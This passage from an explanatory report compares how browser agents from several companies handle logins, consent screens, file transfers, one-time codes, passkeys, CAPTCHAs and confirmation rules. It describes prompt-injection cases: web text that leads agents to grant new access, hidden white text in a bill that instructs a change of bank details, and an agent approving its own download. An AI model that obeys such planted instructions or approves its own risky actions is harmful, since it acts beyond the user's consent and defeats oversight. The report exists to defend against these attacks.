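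A browser agent can also reach a consent screen in the user's signed-in browser and press "Allow" itself. The service then records a consent that the account holder never gave. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports that in all 73 attack runs, text on a web page led undefended agents to authorise new access that the user's task had never named. A check at the service blocked every such request. The agents ran on an open-source framework without the confirmation rules of commercial products, so the result shows what those rules have to prevent but gives little evidence of how often they fail.

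Anthropic calls this kind of action "granting authorizations". Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists it among the actions for which Claude asks permission even on sites where the user has chosen to always allow actions. The guide says this rule holds in every permission mode, but it also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. These statements are hard to reconcile, so a cautious user would avoid that mode wherever consent screens might appear.

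OpenAI is stricter about new permissions than about logins. A user can approve a login in the original request, but the agent must ask again right before it changes account permissions or creates lasting access, such as an API key. The extra confirmation is justified because lasting access may go to a third party, continue long after the agent has finished, and remain even if the user changes the password.

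Asking for the user's consent outside the browser is safer, because an agent that controls only the browser can't approve its own request. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the agent sends its request to the identity provider (the service that verifies the user's identity), which then sends a consent prompt to a device the user has already registered, such as a phone.

| Design | What the person approves | What the model sees | What remains exposed |
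|---|---|---|---|
| Agent types | The login, sometimes in the original request | The password | Every copy of the password, and the open session |
| Person types | No separate question; the person signs in | The page before and after | A password typed into a fake page, and the open session |
| Password manager fills | Use of a saved login, for one task or until withdrawn | At most the username and details of the site | The open session |
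| OAuth | A program and its list of permissions | The data it requests, and the token only if the developer exposes it | Everything the permissions allow, until expiry or revocation |

### Signing in to the electricity supplier

Suppose the supplier's real address is brightgrid.example, and a fraudster has copied its sign-in page to brightgrid-bills.example. The user asks for the latest bill, and the agent opens the fraudster's page from the search results.

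If the user has put the password in the request, the agent may type it without asking. The fraudster has it as soon as the agent types the last character. The page then shows a wrong-password error, and the agent may try again or tell the user that the login failed. Either way, the user does not learn that somebody else can now open the account. A confirmation would help only if it showed the full address and the user noticed the extra word in it.

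With 1Password for Claude, the request shows the address brightgrid-bills.example, and 1Password finds no login saved for that site. The user can search for the supplier's login and select it by hand, but 1Password won't fill it on a page with a different address. If no login is suggested, the user has good reason to refuse and give Claude the right address. On the genuine page, the request shows the supplier's login selected. The user approves it with a fingerprint, and 1Password fills and submits the form. The supplier then texts a code to the user's phone. The user has to provide this code because 1Password fills only the codes it generates itself.

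### What the agent can do once it is signed in

On the genuine page, all the designs that use a password leave the browser signed in as the user. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts: "The agent acts inside the signed-in session." 1Password's guarantees cover how it stores, releases and fills the login. What Claude does on the website afterwards depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

The login session doesn't show what the user approved. The user agreed that Claude could use the login to fetch a bill, but the supplier's website receives only a cookie showing that the account holder has signed in, so it will accept a request to change the bank details as readily as a request for the bill. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes a related criticism of OAuth systems, which treat delegation mainly as issuing tokens that record consent, and proposes checking an agent's authority while the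 agent works.

The nine-hour cap applies only to 1Password's copy of the login. The supplier decides how long its own session lasts, so the browser may still be signed in the next day. Operator's settings let users log out of every site with one click, and users who sign in for a single errand have good reason to do so afterwards. 1Password records each approval in the login's usage history, but not what the agent does after signing in. *Delegation Rights* argues that users should be able to see what the agent did, when and under what authorisation.

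Some safeguards limit the session itself. Chrome's design restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. According to Parker, it keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, although Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the second list. The restriction makes it harder for an injected instruction to send data from the supplier's site to an unrelated one. But it can't let the agent fetch the bill and also stop it from closing the account, because both happen on the supplier's site, where the agent needs permission to click.

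The risk increases when one task involves several accounts. SiliconANGLE reports that 1Password can supply logins for multiple sites in one task, so that Claude doesn't have to keep asking. If Claude signs in to the user's email, bank and electricity supplier for the same task, a malicious email in the inbox could contain instructions meant to steer what Claude does in the other two accounts.

Limiting what the agent may do after sign-in requires either a separate confirmation for each consequential step or a service that enforces the limit itself. If the electricity supplier offered a token that could read bills but not edit contact details, the supplier would refuse the agent's request to change the phone number, even if the agent was following instructions on a web page. The user would have to change the number themselves.

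## Downloading and uploading files

An agent might sign in to an electricity supplier's site and download the latest bill. A download like this has up to four stages: the browser requests the file, the browser saves it to disk, a program opens it and, for some file types, the computer runs code from it. Each stage carries a different risk, and developers disagree about which one should require a person's confirmation.

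### From request to execution

A download request can go to the wrong place, because a link labelled "November bill" may lead to any address. Some pages also start a download as soon as they load, without a click.

Saving a file can overwrite an existing one. A browser usually avoids this by adding a number to the name, so a second bill.pdf becomes bill (1).pdf, but a script that the agent writes may replace the old file. The folder matters too, because colleagues can open anything saved in a shared folder, and some folders hold programs that the computer runs every time it starts. File names can also be misleading, because Windows hides familiar file extensions by default and shows a program called bill.pdf.exe as bill.pdf.

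Opening a file can trigger a flaw in the program that displays it. An agent's model may also read the file and encounter hidden instructions. For example, a bill could contain instructions to change the account's bank details, written in white text on a white background so that the user sees an ordinary bill. Malware scanners are unlikely to flag the text because it contains no harmful code. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat PDFs as untrusted, even those the user supplied, and Anthropic prohibits Claude from following instructions it finds in emails or web content.

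Running a downloaded file is the most dangerous stage. A program running under the user's account can usually read the user's documents and may be able to copy the browser's signed-in sessions. OpenAI requires confirmation at this stage, while Anthropic requires it before the download. The difference makes some sense, because an agent confined to the browser has no role after the file is saved and so has to ask before downloading it. OpenAI's guide also covers agents that control a whole desktop and could run the file themselves.

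### Where the file ends up

The same file can do far less damage on a disposable machine. OpenAI's guide explains how to set up a container, an isolated environment that works much like a separate computer. The container cannot reach outside websites, and stopping it deletes every file inside. OpenAI warns developers not to give it access to personal files or credentials, which leaves a malicious program little to steal. For tasks that need the internet, the company recommends a virtual machine, or network rules that allow only the sites the task requires. Such rules limit where a program could send stolen data.

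Under the earlier rule for when to ask, p × q × L > c, the answer can depend on where the program runs. As an invented example, suppose one downloaded program in 1,000 is malicious and the user would refuse half of those when asked. If an infection of the user's own computer costs $5,000, asking prevents an average loss of $2.50, five times the cost of a 50-cent interruption. If the program runs in a container that costs $5 to replace, asking prevents an average loss of a quarter of a cent, far less than the interruption costs.

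Remote browsers only partly fit this description. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, still holds the user's signed-in sessions. Hidden instructions in a file are just as dangerous there, because the model reads the same text wherever the file is stored. If the user wants the bill on a laptop, the file has to move there, along with anything harmful in it.

Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser inside the company's desktop app that has its own logins and leaves the user's tabs alone. This separation protects the user's accounts, but the browser still runs on the user's computer.

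### What each product requires

| Product | Downloads | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Asks first, even on sites the user always allows; never downloads from untrusted sources | Asks before entering sensitive information; no separate upload rule |
| ChatGPT's Chrome extension | Asks first, according to its store listing | Asks first, according to its store listing |
| ChatGPT's desktop browser | "May ask" before saving | No specific rule in the guide to the browser |
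| OpenAI's rules for developers | Agent must ask before running or installing software | The original request can be enough |
| agent-browser | No restriction unless the developer adds one | No restriction unless the developer adds one |

The rule for Claude in Chrome is sensible because a user can trust a site without trusting every file on it. For example, a user may reasonably choose to always allow a webmail site, but strangers can send attachments there. However, downloading isn't one of the three kinds of action that Anthropic lists as needing explicit permission in every mode, so Claude will probably save files without asking in "Skip all approvals" mode. The ban on untrusted sources is meant to apply whatever the user allows.

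OpenAI has loosened its rules on downloads. When Atlas came out in October 2025, OpenAI said that its agent could not download files. A year later, ChatGPT could download them in the user's own Chrome. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* listing in the Chrome Web Store, updated in December 2026, promises that ChatGPT "will always ask" before downloading or uploading files, but also advertises bulk downloads. Asking about each file would make bulk downloads impractical, so one approval presumably covers many files. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* also lets administrators decide whether Codex users may save approvals for downloads and uploads across all websites, so "always ask" is probably the default setting. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says only that ChatGPT "may ask before saving a file" in that browser.

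Developers who build their own agents have to choose such rules themselves. The open command-line tool agent-browser lets an agent control a browser. According to agent-browser's *Security*, the tool can block downloads and uploads or hold them for confirmation, but both controls are off by default. Once a developer turns confirmation on, the tool denies any request that nobody answers within 60 seconds.

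The tool sorts commands by name and groups saving a page as a PDF with taking screenshots, so a rule covering only downloads would let the agent write that PDF to disk without asking. Approval in the standard mode is itself a command, so an agent with free use of the command line could approve its own download unless the developer blocks it from using that command. The tool's interactive mode asks for approval in a terminal and denies the action if no terminal is attached, which makes an accidental approval less likely.

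### Judging whether a source is trustworthy

Anthropic's guide doesn't define an untrusted source, so Claude has to judge which sources to trust. The site's address is the obvious clue, but it identifies the host and not necessarily the file's author. Large file-sharing services host strangers' uploads under a well-known address, while a small electricity supplier may be genuine even if Claude doesn't recognize it. The page's own assurances, such as a badge saying that the file is free of viruses, don't show that it is safe, because a fraudster can copy them.

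How the agent reached the file is better evidence. An address that the user typed or saved deserves more trust than a link in an email. In *CredLeakBench*, a list of genuine addresses helped most models with sign-ins. The file type should also match the request. A bill is normally a PDF, so a program or compressed archive is suspicious even on the right site. An agent could reasonably go ahead when both the address and the file type fit, and otherwise ask or refuse.

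Wrongly trusting a fake page is a worse mistake than wrongly distrusting the supplier. A user whose supplier is distrusted loses only the minute it takes to download the bill by hand. If Claude trusts a fake page, the ban has failed, and only the confirmation and the computer's own defences still protect the user.

### Checks that need no question

Browsers and operating systems inspect downloads whether or not an agent started them. They use three main methods:

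- A reputation service looks up the file or its source in a database. It is good at recognising known malware and widely used programs, and poor at judging a file that nobody has seen before.
- A file-origin mark records that a file came from the internet. Windows and macOS both use such marks, for example to show a warning before a downloaded program first runs. The software that saves the file has to add the mark, and command-line download tools generally don't, so a file that the agent fetches with a script may arrive without one.
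- A malware scanner compares the file's contents with known malicious code or watches what the program does when it runs.

Google's *Help right where you need it* describes an optional Chrome setting that gives faster protection against dangerous downloads, websites and extensions but sends browsing data to Google.

Scanners can also disagree. ClawHub's *Gemini Computer Use* page offers a downloadable skill, a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent to control a browser. VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, rated it "Benign", while a scan by OpenClaw rated it "Suspicious" with high confidence. One of OpenClaw's complaints was that the skill was listed as needing no settings, although its script required a key for Google's Gemini service. Users would expect a Gemini skill to need a Gemini key, so the mismatch looks more like a careless listing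 than an attack. But it doesn't show whether the rest of the code is safe, and few users could judge that themselves.

A user asked about a download is a poor replacement for a malware scanner, but can catch mistakes that a scanner misses. The user knows whether they wanted a file at all, which company should have sent it and what kind of file it should be. A scanner will pass somebody else's bill if the PDF contains no malware.

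When a scanner or browser raises a warning, the agent shouldn't dismiss it. OpenAI requires the user to take over before an agent bypasses a browser's safety barrier, such as an insecure-connection warning. It also lets the agent accept third-party "are you sure?" messages on the basis of the user's original request. A malware warning seems to belong with the safety barriers, though a model under pressure to finish a task could misclassify it as a routine message.

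### A useful question about the bill

| Detail | What the user should see | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| File name | brightgrid-bill-november-2026.pdf | A second ending, as in .pdf.exe |
| Type | PDF document | A program, script or archive |
| Source | brightgrid.example | brightgrid-bills.example, or an unrelated file host |
| Destination | Downloads folder on this computer; no existing file affected | A shared folder, or the replacement of an older bill |

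The browser should supply details such as the file's name and type, because a misled model may repeat whatever the page gave it. At first, the browser has only the type that the website declares. It can get more reliable information by holding the download under a temporary name and inspecting the contents before prompting the user to keep or discard the file.

Asking the user to confirm a download adds little when they have just requested that file from that company and every detail is as expected. Confirmation is much more useful when the user never asked for a download. Anthropic gives the example of a to-do list containing invisible instructions for Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document. If Claude asks to download the statements, a user who wanted help with a to-do list has good reason to stop the task before anything leaves the bank's site.

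### Software packages

Coding agents often download software. To add a library to a project, an agent runs an installation command that downloads the package and often executes part of it within seconds, because many packages can run their own scripts during installation. This leaves no chance to inspect the files before the code runs. The command may also download dozens of other packages that the first one depends on, so a person who approves one package may receive code from many people they don't know. The package name can also be wrong, and attackers register names similar to popular ones to exploit such mistakes.

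A household downloads an electricity bill once a month, while a programmer's agent may need several packages in an afternoon. Confirming each download takes time, and the person often knows only the package's name. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex relies first on restrictions instead. Network access is off by default, so the agent can't fetch a package from the internet until someone allows it. On the user's computer, the operating system also confines Codex to a limited area, typically the project's folder, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

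A malicious installation script inside that area could damage the project but could not easily reach the rest of the disk. The protection ends if the programmer later runs the finished project, including the package, outside that area. Network access during installation may also let the script send the project's code elsewhere.

Under OpenAI's rules for computer use, the original request can cover code that the model generated, but newly downloaded scripts need a fresh confirmation. However, the model can write a single command that downloads a stranger's script and runs it. A developer who checks only who wrote the command will miss that script, so the check also has to cover whatever the command downloads.

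### Uploads

Uploading a private file puts a copy outside the user's control. The user can delete an unwanted download before opening it, but can't retrieve copies that a website has already made. Many sites begin receiving a file as soon as someone selects it, so a confirmation at the final "Submit" button may come too late.

The published rules nevertheless cover uploads in less detail. Anthropic lists downloading among the actions that need approval on an always-allowed site, but an upload needs approval there only if it counts as entering potentially sensitive information. OpenAI lets the user approve an upload in the original request. It also classes files about a person as sensitive data, for which the user's consent must be narrow and specific. "Send BrightGrid the meter photo I took today" would meet that standard, unlike "send them whatever they need". According to Google, Gemini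 Spark shares necessary information, which can include files, with third parties when it acts for the user. The agent partly decides what is necessary.

Chrome provides a firmer barrier for OpenAI's extension, one that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI tells users who want Codex to upload files from their computer to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" in the extension's settings. This control is crude because it applies to the whole extension rather than to one file or website, though a user who needs it for a single upload can turn it off afterwards. OpenAI's enterprise controls are more precise, with separate upload and download rules for each site. An administrator could let Codex download invoices from a supplier's website without letting it upload anything there.

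A user who disputes an electricity bill might ask the agent to upload a photograph of the meter. If the agent finds IMG_4512.jpg, which shows the meter, and IMG_4513.jpg, which shows a letter from the user's doctor, the user may not be able to tell them apart by file name. The confirmation request should therefore include a small preview of the picture and the address of the site that will receive it. A photograph may also contain the location where it was taken, and a spreadsheet may contain hidden sheets. A preview won't show either, so software has to remove such data or warn the user about it before the upload begins.

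## One-time codes, CAPTCHAs, passkeys and identity checks

An agent with the right password may still be unable to get into the electricity account. The supplier may text a code, show a CAPTCHA, ask for a passkey or, if it suspects fraud, request a photograph of an identity card. Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, writes that the internet's trust systems depend on "the reasonable assumption that a human is at the keyboard". If an agent completes the check, the site's operator may wrongly conclude that a human did.

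| Check | What the site wants to establish | What it still learns if an agent completes the check |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The visitor has a particular phone or can open a particular mailbox | The agent, or somebody helping it, could read the code |
| Passkey | The visitor has the account's key and, if the site requires it, has unlocked it in person | The key signed the request; whether a person did anything depends on the device |
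| CAPTCHA | A human is acting | The visitor could solve the puzzle |
| Identity document | The visitor's legal identity | Somebody had a picture of the document |
| Live face check | The person named on the document is in front of the camera | Nothing reliable, unless that person took part |

### One-time codes and shared mailboxes

A second factor protects an account because a thief has to steal two things, usually the password and access to the phone or mailbox that receives the code. When the supplier texts a code, the user also has to look at the message, which often includes the code's purpose. A text that begins "Use this code to change your bank details" would alarm a user who only wanted a bill.

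Suppose the supplier emails its codes and the user lets the agent manage their inbox. The agent types the password, opens the email and enters the six-digit code. The supplier records a normal two-factor sign-in, but anyone who had taken control of the agent, as Zenity's researchers did with Claude's extension, would have both factors.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much protection can be lost when an agent has access to both a password and the mailbox that receives the codes. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting the password and, independently, a 1 per cent chance of getting into the mailbox. The chance of the thief doing both is 1 in 10,000. If an attacker also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the agent, the total risk rises to about 11 in 10,000. That is eleven times the original risk, even though the agent is ten times less likely to be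 taken over than the password is to be stolen or the mailbox broken into.

Emailed codes were a weak second factor even before agents existed. Many sites let anyone who can open the mailbox reset the password, so a thief with access to the mailbox may not need the password at all. Agents make this weakness worse because an agent with access to the mailbox also reads whatever strangers send there.

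Texted codes keep the factors further apart, unless the user mirrors their phone's messages to the computer where the agent works. The errand also includes changing the contact number. If the supplier sends its codes to that number, an agent following a malicious instruction could enter an attacker's number instead, and the attacker would receive all future codes. A careful supplier would send a code to the old number before accepting the new one.

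OpenAI classes one-time codes as sensitive data and tells developers that an agent may use only values the user has provided or explicitly authorised. An agent that finds a code in the user's inbox should therefore stop and ask, even if the user has already approved the sign-in.

### Passkeys and the person's gesture

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The site stores the public key, and an authenticator (a phone, a security key or a piece of software) holds the private one. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, is the web standard for how browsers and sites use passkeys. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the authenticator with the site's address. The authenticator prompts the user for a gesture, then signs a response that the site checks with the public key.

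A passkey resists phishing better than a code because the signature covers the site's address. A fraudster who runs brightgrid-bills.example can forward a code typed there to the real supplier within seconds. A passkey saved for brightgrid.example works at login.brightgrid.example, but the browser won't use it on the fraudster's page.

The standard defines two tests that a gesture can satisfy:

- **User presence** usually means touching the authenticator. The result is a simple yes or no, and anyone's finger will do.
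- **User verification** means that the authenticator checks a PIN, fingerprint or face before it uses the key. The check happens inside the authenticator, which reports the result to the site.

The default setting requests verification where possible but doesn't require it, so a site that needs verification must require it explicitly. Verification shows that the same user unlocked the key each time, but doesn't reveal the person's name. W3C notes that this "user" may be several people, such as a couple who have both registered fingerprints on one tablet.

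The standard treats the passkey gesture as consent to the sign-in, so a person has to make it. An agent confined to web pages can click "Sign in with a passkey", but it can't put a finger on a sensor, and no text on a page can change that. The protection is weaker if the agent controls the whole desktop and knows the PIN, since it might be able to type it into the prompt.

The standard also allows authenticators that are only software, and even keys stored on a server. If an agent could operate such an authenticator by itself, a valid signature would prove only that the agent had access to the key. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face-recognition company, argues more broadly that a service can't tell from a passkey alone whether a human or an agent authorised an action. This goes too far for a security key that signs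 only after somebody touches it. The site still has to know that it is dealing with such a device, however. WebAuthn lets authenticators supply signed evidence of their type, but many consumer passkeys come without it.

iProov's answer is an open-source specification that uses proof an agent can't supply, such as a live face. That would show that a living person took part in the approval, but it wouldn't show that they had read the request. Passkeys have the same gap. W3C defines consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", which no sensor can measure. If the supplier asks for a passkey before it changes the contact number, the prompt on the user's phone will normally name the site but not the new number. The user could approve a wrong digit, or an attacker's number, with a perfectly genuine fingerprint.

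Passkeys are also awkward for an agent in a remote browser. Phones and security keys connect to a browser over short-range links such as USB or Bluetooth, but the remote browser may be in a data centre hundreds of miles away. The developer has to relay the request to the user's device, or the user has to sign in another way.

Adding a passkey to an account needs more care than using one, because an attacker who got an agent to register a new passkey in a signed-in session could sign in later without the agent. W3C tells sites not to count a new passkey's first report of user verification as a factor, because they have no reason yet to trust the device behind it. OpenAI requires a fresh confirmation when an agent creates lasting access, which includes registering a passkey.

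### CAPTCHAs

AI models can often pass CAPTCHAs, so a solved CAPTCHA is poor evidence that a human is present. Solving one still takes some time or money, which may deter somebody who wants to open ten thousand accounts.

In January 2025, OpenAI had its agent ask the user before logging in or solving a CAPTCHA, and it has since relaxed the rule only for logins. Under OpenAI's current developer guide, the agent must ask immediately before solving each CAPTCHA, whatever the user said earlier.

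Anthropic says Claude cannot bypass "bot authorizations", though this ban is missing from the main list of prohibited actions in the same guide. The wording does not make clear whether ticking an "I'm not a robot" box at the user's request counts as bypassing. Google's Gemini Spark hands every sign-in to the user, who would presumably also complete any CAPTCHA on the sign-in page.

OpenAI's confirmation doesn't let the website decide whether the agent may proceed, but it can help the user spot a scam. Some fraudulent pages imitate CAPTCHAs to trick visitors into running commands on their own computers, and a pause gives the user a chance to question why the site would need that.

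If the user takes over and solves the CAPTCHA, the site has tested a real person, though the agent may then make the next fifty requests. That is enough for a supplier that wants to know that a customer is behind the visit, but it doesn't help a ticket seller keep out automated buyers.

### Documents, faces and ages

An agent can upload a stored passport scan, but the scan is weak evidence of identity because a thief could have it too. Sites that need stronger evidence add a live face check, which may require the user to turn their head in front of a camera. The agent can open the page and explain the instructions, but the user has to appear on camera themselves.

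Anthropic prohibits Claude from handling sensitive ID data, so users have to complete document checks themselves. It also prohibits Claude from creating accounts. This inconveniences a user who is moving house and wants a new electricity account, but it also stops Claude from creating accounts in bulk, which many CAPTCHAs and phone checks are meant to prevent. OpenAI counts government identifiers and biometrics as sensitive data, but it allows an agent to pass them on if the user has specifically approved that use.

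OpenAI also lets the user's original request authorise the agent to pass an age check. This is reasonable if the check is a button that says "I am over 18", because the site gets an unsupported claim whether the user or the agent clicks it. However, the agent usually knows the user's age only because the user has stated it, so a child can give the same approval. If the site asks for a document or an image of the user's face, the rules on sensitive data also apply, and the agent must not guess or invent any details.

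A digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials, could let the user prove their age without giving the agent a passport scan. The wallet can send a site a signed statement, for example that the holder is an adult. According to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026), the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European pilot project, regard the European Union's planned wallets as part of the foundation for trustworthy agents. The wallet would still need to ask the user before releasing anything, or the agent could give out proofs of age on its own.

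### Signed requests from agents

A site that can't reliably tell people from programs can try to establish who runs the program. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed, lets an agent's operator sign the requests that the agent sends to websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how the company's remote browser does this. For the electricity supplier, the exchange would go as follows:

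1. OpenAI publishes its public keys at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. The cloud browser requests a page from the supplier and adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. One names chatgpt.com as the sender, another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the third contains the signature.
3. The supplier's firewall, or the company that delivers its web pages, retrieves OpenAI's public key.
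4. The firewall reassembles the signed parts in the listed order and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the firewall applies the supplier's rule for ChatGPT, which may be to admit, slow down or block it.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, and a site that makes a mistake there will turn away genuine requests from the agent it meant to admit. Engineers at the ticket marketplace SeatGeek warn against several such mistakes, such as putting extra quotation marks around the sender's name or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. To find such mistakes, they ran real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's code and compared the results with their own.

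Companies have adopted the method before the standard is finished. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group published on 1 September 2026. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish signing keys. Elimelech (2026), in *web-bot-auth*, names Cloudflare, Vercel and Amazon's web firewall as services that already check signatures, and says that Google is experimenting with signing for one of its agents. Support from large providers is a poor guide to how many websites have turned the checks on.

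A valid signature identifies OpenAI, not the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks the agent as one that end users can control, so a customer buying one concert ticket and a tout buying two hundred may arrive with the same signature. The site still needs a sign-in to tell them apart and purchase limits for each account.

OpenAI's instructions also cover only its cloud browser. An agent in the user's own Chrome sends requests from the same browser and internet connection as the user, so a site may be unable to tell them apart. Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents, because sites can block identified agents more easily. Identifying them is probably still worthwhile for an honest operator, since sites already block unidentified remote browsers.

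### Approval on another device

OpenID's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, moves the user's approval to a separate device, much like the phone prompt that *AI Identity* describes. If the electricity supplier supported it, the agent would ask the supplier's identity service for access and name the user. The service would give the agent a reference number and send a prompt to the user's phone. Once the user approved the request, perhaps with a fingerprint, the service would give the agent an access token. The agent would never handle a password or code, and the user wouldn't need to see the agent's browser.

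The request can include a short message that appears on the phone, such as "Change contact number to 555 0142". The program asking for access supplies that message, so it is no more trustworthy than the reason Claude gives 1Password. A safer approach is for the supplier to write the message itself, based on the change it is about to make. CIBA's main weakness for consumers is that it works only if the site's identity service supports it, and a small supplier with an ordinary login form probably won't.

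Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that in October 2026 the vendor Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents, and another vendor, Proof, extended its service for signed authorisations. Businesses are more likely than households to buy either product, because somebody has to connect it to the systems the agent uses.

For payments, the user can sign a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. In Google's original design for its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact purchase, while a user who will be away signs one in advance that sets limits. A mandate might allow one payment to BrightGrid of up to $120 before the end of November. If a malicious page caused the agent to try to pay $900 to somebody else, the payment system could detect that the mandate didn't cover it.

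Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is compatible with AP2. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof log of the actions the user authorised. Such a log is useful in a dispute because neither the shop nor the agent's developer can rewrite it. It doesn't show that the user understood what they signed, and a payment mandate doesn't cover a change of contact number.

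Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the alliance has two groups working on agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, whose task is closer to the electricity errand. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group wants users to be able to let an agent sign in for them without giving it their credentials, see what it did and withdraw its access. The group also wants services to be able to distinguish a user's actions from an agent's.

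None of this is ready for ordinary sign-ins. McConvey's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* described the FIDO Alliance, Visa, Mastercard and the card-standards body EMVCo as still working on their frameworks in September 2026. The same month, Shikiar wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that nobody had settled how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. He has an interest in seeing a FIDO standard adopted, but the unfinished specifications support his description.

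### Handover, and people who can't do the check

Until such standards arrive, handing control to the user is the best default for codes, passkeys and face checks. The site then gets roughly the evidence the check was designed to provide, and the user sees any warning in the text message or on the phone. Handover usually takes less than a minute.

Handing a verification step to the user works badly when they are away. Texted codes often expire within minutes, so if an agent requests one while the user is asleep, it will usually expire before they wake up. The agent should stop before it presses "Send code" and wait until the user says they are ready.

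The more serious problem is that some people use an agent because they can't do the steps a handover gives back to them. A blind user may not be able to solve a picture puzzle, someone with a tremor may not be able to drag a puzzle piece into place, and someone with poor short-term memory may forget a six-digit code before typing it in. Audio puzzles help some of these people, but not users who are both deaf and blind. Under version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, sites should not make sign-in depend on a puzzle unless they offer another method or help with the puzzle. But object-recognition puzzles, which include many CAPTCHAs, are exempt.

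For disabled users, OpenAI's rule on CAPTCHAs is better than Anthropic's, since the agent can continue once the user agrees. A site can reasonably object that spammers would claim the same exception, and it has no good way to check who is disabled. Signed requests partly solve this, because the site could admit an agent from a known operator without a CAPTCHA and limit how many accounts it opens or tickets it buys.

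The other checks depend more on the user's decision than on their typing. A person who can't copy a code may easily use a fingerprint or spoken approval on a phone they have already set up for their needs, and the agent can then fill in the form. Fingerprint and face checks also fail for some people, so a supplier that requires one needs to offer an alternative, such as a PIN or a telephone check by staff.

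## Who sets the rules and how they vary with site, task and user

Companies differ on whether their agents may solve a CAPTCHA for a blind user, and on most of the other steps described so far. The company behind the model sets some rules, and a business that builds a product on the model, an employer's administrator and the user can each add others. The rules also vary by site, so an agent that can click freely on a recipe page may have to stop before opening a bank's page.

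### Five layers

| Layer | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-wide policy | The company that provides the model or agent | Claude in Chrome may not make purchases |
| Business policy | A company building its own product on the model | A travel firm's agent asks before every booking |
| Administrator's policy | The user's employer | Claude may open only the sites on a company list |
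| Permission mode | The user, in the settings | Claude asks before each action |
| Task instruction | The user, in the request | "Sign in to BrightGrid and download November's bill" |

A household with a ready-made browser agent usually deals with only the first and the last two layers.

A rule at any layer can be a limit, which lower layers can't loosen, or a default, which they can. The ban on purchases is a limit, because no setting lets the user lift it. Claude's starting mode is a default. Users need to know which kind they are relying on, because a default may have changed since they last checked.

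According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to follow both a platform-level policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that a business can write for itself. The business puts its policy in the developer message, which is text that its software sends to the model separately from the user's request. OpenAI's policy takes priority over the business's policy, which takes priority over the user's instructions. OpenAI can also correct the platform-level policy quickly when it finds a problem.

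When it released the earlier GPT-5.4, OpenAI presented custom confirmation policies as a way to suit "different levels of risk tolerance". This is useful for a firm testing its own website with invented customers, because asking for confirmation there would prevent no harm. It is more worrying when the business chooses the risk tolerance and the customer bears the loss. A travel firm might sell more tickets if its agent never asked for confirmation, but some customers might pay for the wrong dates. The system card doesn't list the confirmations that a business isn't allowed to remove, so customers can't tell how far the platform policy protects them.

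A written policy also works only if the model applies it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.94 out of 1 on OpenAI's general test of confirmations, so a business still needs permission rules in its own software.

### Approval in advance and at the moment of action

OpenAI's current guidance for developers sorts sensitive actions by when the user's approval counts.

| When approval counts | Actions |
|---|---|
| In the original request | Signing in to a site the user asked to visit; accepting a browser's permission prompts; uploading, moving or renaming files; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |
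| Immediately before the action | Deleting data; changing who can access something; confirming a payment; sending or posting on the user's behalf; changing VPN or security settings; taking medical-care actions; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing |
| Never, because the user must take over | The final step of a password change; getting past a security warning or a paywall |

The timing makes sense given what the user knows when agreeing. A user who says "Sign in to BrightGrid" has already decided everything necessary. When a user says "Delete my duplicate photos," nobody has yet worked out which photos are duplicates, but the agent can show the user all 212 of them just before deleting them.

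Payments fit this explanation less well. A user who writes "pay BrightGrid $84.10 from my current account" has fixed the payee, the amount and the account, yet the guidance still requires another confirmation. An agent that follows the guidance can't pay the bill overnight. The extra confirmation protects the user if the page adds a fee at the last step, but software could detect a changed amount and ask only then.

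If the original request is unclear about an action in the first row, the agent has to ask right before taking it. Because the question comes so late, someone who has gone out for the afternoon may come home to find the task stopped at its last step.

The agent may ask the user to confirm several risky actions at once if all of them are imminent and well defined. For example, it could ask to "delete these four drafts and send this reply", but not to "deal with anything else that comes up", because the user can't judge unspecified steps.

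When the model requests several clicks at once, the application must stop before the first one that needs approval. If the user refuses, the application must report to the model which clicks it carried out and which it did not. Otherwise the model could continue as if every click had happened.

### Sensitive sites

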